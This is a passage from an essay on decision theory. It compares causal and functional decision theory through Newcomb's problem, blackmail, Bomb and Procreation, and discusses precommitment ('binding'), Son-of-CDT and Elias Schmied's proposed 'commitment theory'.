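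*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for constructing a problem case for any decision theory. One could take this to show that, for any theory, another does better in at least one case. One response is to deny that followers of different theories face equivalent problems in these cases. Skalse notes that an account of equivalence that blocks the argument would also affect how one compares theories in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that no theory does best in every setting, which is why they rely on the idea of a fair problem.

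### Binding oneself in advance

Supporters of CDT can agree that an agent should sometimes arrange to act as FDT recommends. Schwarz thinks it is uncontroversial that she should commit herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if she can do so before the predictor makes his forecast. He calls this "binding", a term from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. An agent who binds herself turns her future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without weighing the options in light of what she wants and knows.

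This ability would be useful well beyond Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne show that it would help with several puzzles about infinitely many decisions, and they conclude that ideally rational agents need it. Schwarz adds that it would let people make credible threats and promises, and would protect some agents from a sure loss in a series of decisions. Christopher Meacham compares the claim that ideally rational agents need this ability to the claim that they need to be able to choose at random, which he considers clearly false. Schwarz has defended the second claim and has some sympathy for both.

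According to Schwarz, Wolfgang Spohn goes further and suggests that everyone should bind themselves now, in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor without warning. One could generalise this so that people always do what an agent who does well in the relevant kind of situation would do. It may then seem unnecessary for them to do this blindly, since they could work out what successful agents are disposed to do and choose it for that reason.

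According to Schwarz, this line of thought leads to a family of theories that includes FDT, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the "cohesive expected utility theory" that Meacham considers. David Gauthier had argued similarly in *Morals by Agreement* that if a disposition is rational to adopt, then acting on it is rational too. As one admirer of Fisher's theory explains it, an agent asks which disposition an idealised version of herself would have adopted at an earlier "critical point", with only the information available then. In his referee report, Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned Fisher or Gauthier, who had both started from cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma.

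Schwarz does not accept the last step, from binding to deliberate choice. In his view, a rational agent may end up taking one box because she bound herself to it, but she cannot rationally *decide* to take one box, since she has no decision left to make if she is bound and should take both boxes if she isn't.

This answers the difficulty about global CDT by explaining how someone can have an advantageous disposition without ever making an irrational decision. But it may not describe people well. A person who has promised to pay the driver can still think about keeping the money when she reaches the cash machine, and feel tempted to. If she pays anyway because she promised, she seems to be deciding rather than acting automatically. Schwarz would then have to say either that she cares about keeping promises, and so most wants to pay, or that she is making a mistake.

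### Whether CDT agents would choose FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares think the need to bind oneself shows that something is wrong with CDT. They think the correct decision theory should recommend its own use. But an agent who follows CDT and can rewrite how she decides would stop following CDT in future problems. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as though one had committed to it, which saves the trouble of making the commitment.

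The CDT agent would choose to become something close to an FDT agent, but not identical to one. Suppose Newcomb's predictor studies her at noon. Before noon, binding herself to one box raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to do it. After noon, binding can only cost her $1,000, so she would refuse it even if it were free. If she rewrites herself at noon, the agent she becomes will take one box from predictors who study her later and two boxes from those who had already studied her. LessWrong users call this successor "Son-of-CDT". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that she would keep using CDT in any problem already under way.

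An FDT agent does not care when the predictor studied her. A CDT agent has no reason to adopt the part of FDT that applies to forecasts already made, because adopting it cannot change them, and the counterexamples concern such forecasts. An agent who has not bound herself and sees a bomb in Left would give up a great deal to avoid becoming an FDT agent at that moment.

An agent can also choose to acquire a disposition without approving of the acts it produces. Suppose an eccentric pays $1,000,000 to anyone who takes a pill that makes her order the alphabetically first dish on every menu for a week. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking the pill. If the first dish is artichokes and she hates them, it doesn't follow that ordering them is rational. A defender of FDT can reply that the problem is unfair because the eccentric rewards a way of choosing. But this limits the argument from self-endorsement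 to fair problems, and FDT's defenders and critics disagree about which problems are fair.

Some supporters of CDT accept that a rational agent may want her later self to follow a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares, who name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as examples, prefer to reserve the word "rational" for a procedure that the best theory would tell people to keep using. It is reasonable to want this from a theory, but someone who does not already want it has little reason to give up CDT for it.

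Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about information. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold. If she could not see the money, she would take one box, and a predictor who knew this would probably fill it. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold because she takes one box either way. This is awkward for EDT, but a CDT agent wouldn't want the blindfold either, since she would take both boxes even if she couldn't see the money. They say that their arguments about commitment and information depend on the argument that FDT agents get more utility. If so, these arguments cannot settle which measure of utility is right.

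### Who could have bound the man in Procreation

In blackmail and Bomb, there is at least an earlier time when the agent would have wanted to bind herself. With the figures in the table, a CDT agent would pay up to $8,900 to become a refuser if she could do so before the blackmailer chose her victims. She would pay about $100 to become someone who takes Left if she could do so before the predictor ran his simulation. The son in Procreation had no such opportunity. His father did not try to predict him, so no commitment by the son could have affected whether he was born.

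Suppose the man's grandfather wants his future grandson's life to go as well as possible and can bind any of his descendants before they choose. He should bind his son to have a child and leave his grandson free. The grandson will then exist and stay childless, with a life worth $1,000,000, but if the grandfather binds them both to have children, the grandson's life will be worth only $100,000. The grandfather would bind both only if he cared enough about later generations, or if he had to make one rule for every man in the family.

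FDT imposes that last restriction because the father and son run the same function on the same input and so must give the same output. This is a coherent reason for FDT's advice in Procreation, but it means that even someone with unlimited foresight, acting for the man's own sake, would not have bound him to follow that advice.

### Commitment theory

In July 2026, Elias Schmied proposed a way to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational. His essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, starts from the claim, which everyone accepts, that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. Because nobody can foresee every such situation, he suggests a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, which he calls "the great commitment". People can make this commitment before they know exactly what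 it covers, and he calls the study of what it covers commitment theory.

On this account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about when people should make their future selves choose irrationally. The hitchhiker in the city would rather keep her $1,000 and sees no benefit in paying, but she pays because she made the commitment. Schmied imagines the agent in Bomb*, his version of Bomb, weeping, reaching for the safe box, and finding that she cannot betray her past self. He thinks this makes it conceivable that a real person would take the box with the bomb. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment with her life at stake.

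One reader said that he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour an earlier commitment, and perhaps give up a larger sum, but would not burn to death. He accepted that a good predictor would know this and that he would probably have to clean up the glitter. This seems a sensible limit, and a person who adopts it still gets most of the practical benefit, since people often have chances to keep promises in ordinary life and almost never have to decide whether to burn to death because of a dead predictor's prediction.

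Schmied says that commitment theory gives the same recommendations as FDT, but this is doubtful if the commitment is a real event in someone's life. Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who made such a commitment would become Son-of-CDT, not a follower of FDT. Schmied answers that nobody has studied people closely enough before they commit for the difference to matter. That may be true of the real world, but we can stipulate otherwise in a thought experiment. If the predictor in Bomb ran his simulation before the agent committed, her commitment had no effect on where he put the bomb.

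Commitment theory and FDT differ more sharply in Procreation. Another reader observed that such a commitment would cover only what a person learns after making it, and so would avoid advice about controlling whether one exists. A man who makes the great commitment at twenty already knows that he was born, so he has every reason to commit to staying childless. To reach FDT's advice, he would have to ask what he would have committed to before he was conceived, but he had no earlier self to betray. Taken literally, commitment theory therefore gives better advice in Procreation than FDT does.

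The concession about the word "rational" has not satisfied everyone on Schmied's side. Wei Dai thought that the meaning of "rational" mattered more than making the recommendations palatable, and did not want to give up on an account of rationality under which people should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that one could treat decision and commitment as two sides of rationality. In a series of essays called *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he presents his proposal as a starting point and argues that the full view makes sense only with further metaphysical commitments, which he believes are correct.

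If the critics accept commitment theory, the two sides can agree that it is worth becoming someone who refuses blackmail, as long as the blackmailer has not yet decided, and that a person who has really bound herself will refuse when the letter comes. They still disagree about someone who never made any commitment and is now looking at the bomb. Under FDT, she should take Left, because that is the best output for her decision procedure. A critic will say that she has no promise to keep and nothing to gain by taking Left, so she should pay the $100.
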